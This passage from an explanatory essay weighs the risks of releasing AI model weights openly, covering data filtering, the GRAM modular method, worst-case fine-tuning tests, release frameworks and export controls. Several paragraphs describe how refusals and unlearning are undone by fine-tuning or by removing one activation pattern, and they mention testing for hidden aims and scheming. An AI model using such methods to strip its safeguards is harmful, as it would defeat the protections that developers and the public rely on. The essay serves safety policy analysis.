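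Even if maintainers had fixed 75 flaws a week from then on, they would have needed a year to fix all 3,900. They had 14 weeks before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found about as good as Mythos Preview at attacking browsers. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A head start of a few months therefore most helps organisations with their own security staff.

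In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that nobody has fixed. Security researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, and the project was only weeks old. But this means outsiders can't check most of the 10,000 flaws. Mozilla's result is easier to believe because Mozilla fixed the flaws itself.

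A limited release also lets the developer decide who deserves protection. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of relying on a few closed providers.

Z.ai combined the two approaches by giving selected partners access to GLM-5.3 and publishing the weights two weeks later. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing a model's weights for safety reasons. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it could enforce that only on its own service, not on anyone who downloaded the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their best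 hacking models, with no end date for the restriction.

Maintainers also took about two weeks, on average, to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. If one of Z.ai's partners reported a flaw on the first day, the fix might have been ready when the weights came out, but most users wouldn't have installed it yet. The delay gave Z.ai time to test the model and set a useful precedent, but it can't have made the world's software much safer.

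### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to make the weights less dangerous. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't do this, because the knowledge stays in the weights and fine-tuning can bring it out. "Unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, haven't worked well either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

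In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. They searched the data for words associated with biological threats, ran the flagged documents through a classifier, and removed those it classified as dangerous. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

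The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after they were first trained. An attacker would have to teach a filtered model the subject, which is harder than getting a model to produce information it has already learned.

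Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Rathi (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could let a developer remove one dangerous passage and keep the rest of a useful paper.

Better filtering of training data can't stop a model from using dangerous information it gets later. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. Filtering is therefore most effective against people who don't know what to look for. It may also fail on other models. Casper and colleagues cite an OpenAI study that found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works better on whole fields of science than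 on niche topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American company that releases open-weight models, suggests why biology may be a good subject to filter from training data. Much of biology consists of particular experimental results and procedures that a model can't easily work out, so it has to read them somewhere. Hacking is different because much of it is ordinary programming skill used for a bad purpose, and customers want models that program well.

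Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It promised to publish the model's weights by November 4. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company removed hacking data from the training.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
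| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro before the reduction | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Without the reduction, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. The reduction cut that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, to 48. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed, and probably came from training that made the model better at programming and long tasks in general.

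In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) adds that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Changes at that stage can't undo what the base model learned earlier, so this was a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*. Maier praises Moonshot's frankness but notes that it published a launch announcement rather than a technical report. The 81% applies only to the model as released, and someone who fine-tuned it on hacking exercises might recover the missing 9.5 points fairly easily.

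### Knowledge that can be switched off

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. A company that wanted to publish a model without virology knowledge and sell vaccine laboratories a model with it would have to pay for two training runs. AE Studio, an AI company, worked with Anthropic on a way to get both models from one run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls this method GRAM, for "gradient-routed auxiliary modules".

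Before training, researchers add a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, its general weights update as usual. When it trains on text about virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but the training mostly adjusts the module. Knowledge of virology collects there, so deleting the module removes most of that knowledge. With four modules that can each be kept or deleted, a single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 different models. A developer could publish the weights without the modules and give vetted users access to the complete model through its own service.

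Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and hardly affected performance on general text. The resulting model also resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as a model trained on filtered data. But when they used an unlearning method on a finished model, fine-tuning restored nearly all the removed knowledge.

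GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. A filter misses an unlabelled virology paper, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM keeps every module switched on for unlabelled text, and the virology module still does most of the learning. This could be a big advantage because nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

The results also seemed to improve as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but the measure is relative. Roland and colleagues compare each model with one of the same size that trained on everything, and measure how far through training the second model was when it predicted virology text equally well. A score of 0.1 means a tenth of the way through. A large model at that point may be better at virology than a fully trained small one. The larger GRAM models were better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what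 matters to an attacker.

Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and haven't yet turned one into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. The Kimi result suggests that hacking is one of them. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will, although AE Studio advertises that Amodei cited the research in his July response on open weights.

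### Testing the worst case

A developer still has to decide whether a model is safe to publish, however it was trained. Testing the model as released isn't enough, because other people will alter it.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the most dangerous version of the model it could. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They gave the model access to a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they had it practise on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might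 have slightly increased what people could do in biology.

This was a much better test than checking whether gpt-oss refused harmful requests, but it has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI measured only what its own researchers could make the model do in 2025. Attackers can keep the weights and use better fine-tuning methods as they appear, so the real worst case may be worse. Second, tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe", as David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canadian legislators (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

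Second, the comparison with o3 is reassuring only if the tests can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Zhang notes that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts. When nearly every model does well on a test, the scores can't show how much the models differ in ability.

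Thinking Machines ran similar tests on its Inkling models in 2026 and had four outside organisations examine the models. It concluded that they added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. Small increases in risk can add up over many releases, so Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. They don't say who should stop releasing models if the trend looks bad.

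### Rules for deciding

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiered release, in which more capable models have to meet stricter conditions. A developer could publish a weak model freely, but would need good evidence of safety before publishing a strong one. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where they work, suggests that the weights of some future models might be available only to verified users for approved purposes.

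Verified users can leak the file, though. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with 20 users and 87% with 200. A licence won't help much after a leak. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. They also found no common standard for deciding what to release, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

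In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework intended to help fill this gap. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together:

| Dimension | What the developer assesses | What changes when weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment environment | Where people will run the model, and under what controls | The developer can't monitor or restrict its use |
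| Threat source | Who or what might cause harm | One skilled team can strip out the safeguards and share the result with everyone |
| Enabling capability | The harmful things the model makes possible | The developer has to assume hostile fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders also get the model |

A release is too dangerous when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. A model that is too good at hacking to release this year could therefore be acceptable in two years if people fix enough software by then. The model is placed in one of three zones by its developer, who can publish the weights of a "green" model, should restrict or stage the release of a "yellow" one, and should suspend the release of a "red" one.

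The framework is more realistic than rules written for closed models, because it gives little credit to safeguards that users can remove. But it recommends a "holistic judgment" without numbers, and leaves that judgment largely to the developer, which may have commercial reasons to release the model. It presents GLM-5.3 as an example of a carefully structured release without explaining which zone the model belonged in. That opinion isn't independent, because Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, helped to write the framework.

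Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the dangers they analyse because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that releasing weights makes it worse than keeping a model closed. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. They still adopt the red lines that an earlier framework set for all frontier models. Some of those red lines concern loss of control, and a developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses one.

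They are right that the evidence is thin, but hardly anyone has looked for it, and some of the accidents they include suggest the opposite conclusion. For example, they warn that a flaw in a popular model spreads to everything built on it. If the flaw were a hidden aim, that spread would make it harder to contain. A developer can at least test for such aims before release, as Thinking Machines did when it had Apollo Research check Inkling for scheming and sabotage.

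The framework also leaves out Bostrom's main worry, that openness shortens a careful company's lead. A developer that examines only its own model won't see this effect.

### Export controls

A government can try to overrule the developer. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner, even one inside the United States, use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly switched both models off for all customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

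Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days later, according to CAISI. No US government order could have switched that model off. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that strong open models become more attractive when the government restricts American closed ones, so such restrictions may push customers towards models the government can't switch off.

Export controls work best before a model is published. A government can forbid a company under its jurisdiction to send a secret file abroad, and China's October proposals would restrict the overseas deployment of some models. After publication, copies exist in many countries, and American export rules generally exempt software and technology that anyone can already obtain.

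Khawam argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right "chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate, because people need them to run a model and developers need them to train the next one. A government can also forbid its own cloud companies to host a model or do business with its developer. Such measures could limit how many copies of a model an army runs, or delay the model's successor. They would do little to stop a small criminal group, which could run GLM-5.3 on three rented H100 chips.

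### Letting researchers in

Open weights have been very useful to safety researchers, but a company can offer researchers some of the same opportunities without publishing its weights. It can provide structured access, which means keeping the weights on its own computers but letting selected outsiders do more than ordinary customers can.

The mildest version is hosted fine-tuning. Users of Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, supply their own data and choose how to train the model, while the company holds the weights, watches for misuse and can block users. A company can go further and give vetted researchers "white-box" access, which lets them read and change the calculations inside the model. For example, researchers could submit code to run on the company's machines and get back the results but not the weights.

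With white-box access, outsiders could look for hidden aims in a closed model or measure how dangerous it becomes after hostile training. Thinking Machines compares such work to crash-testing cars. Outsiders could study the most capable models, whose weights nobody publishes. A company could also show them versions saved during training, as it can with embedded evaluators.

Structured access carries some risk of misuse. Casper and colleagues note that researchers in several studies have broken models' safeguards through companies' own fine-tuning services, so a company that offers such a service has to check what its users are training. It can at least close an account when it finds a problem.

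The greater difficulty is that researchers need the company's permission. Thinking Machines credits open weights with teaching people how shallow a model's refusals are. In one study, researchers stopped models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single pattern from the models' internal activity. They could test this on models from several developers without asking any of them. If they had needed permission, a company that feared embarrassing results could have turned them away or demanded to see the paper first.

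A law could solve part of this by having a public body choose the researchers and by requiring companies to keep old models available so that others can repeat the experiments. Such a law wouldn't help organisations that can't send their data to an AI company, because they need the weights.
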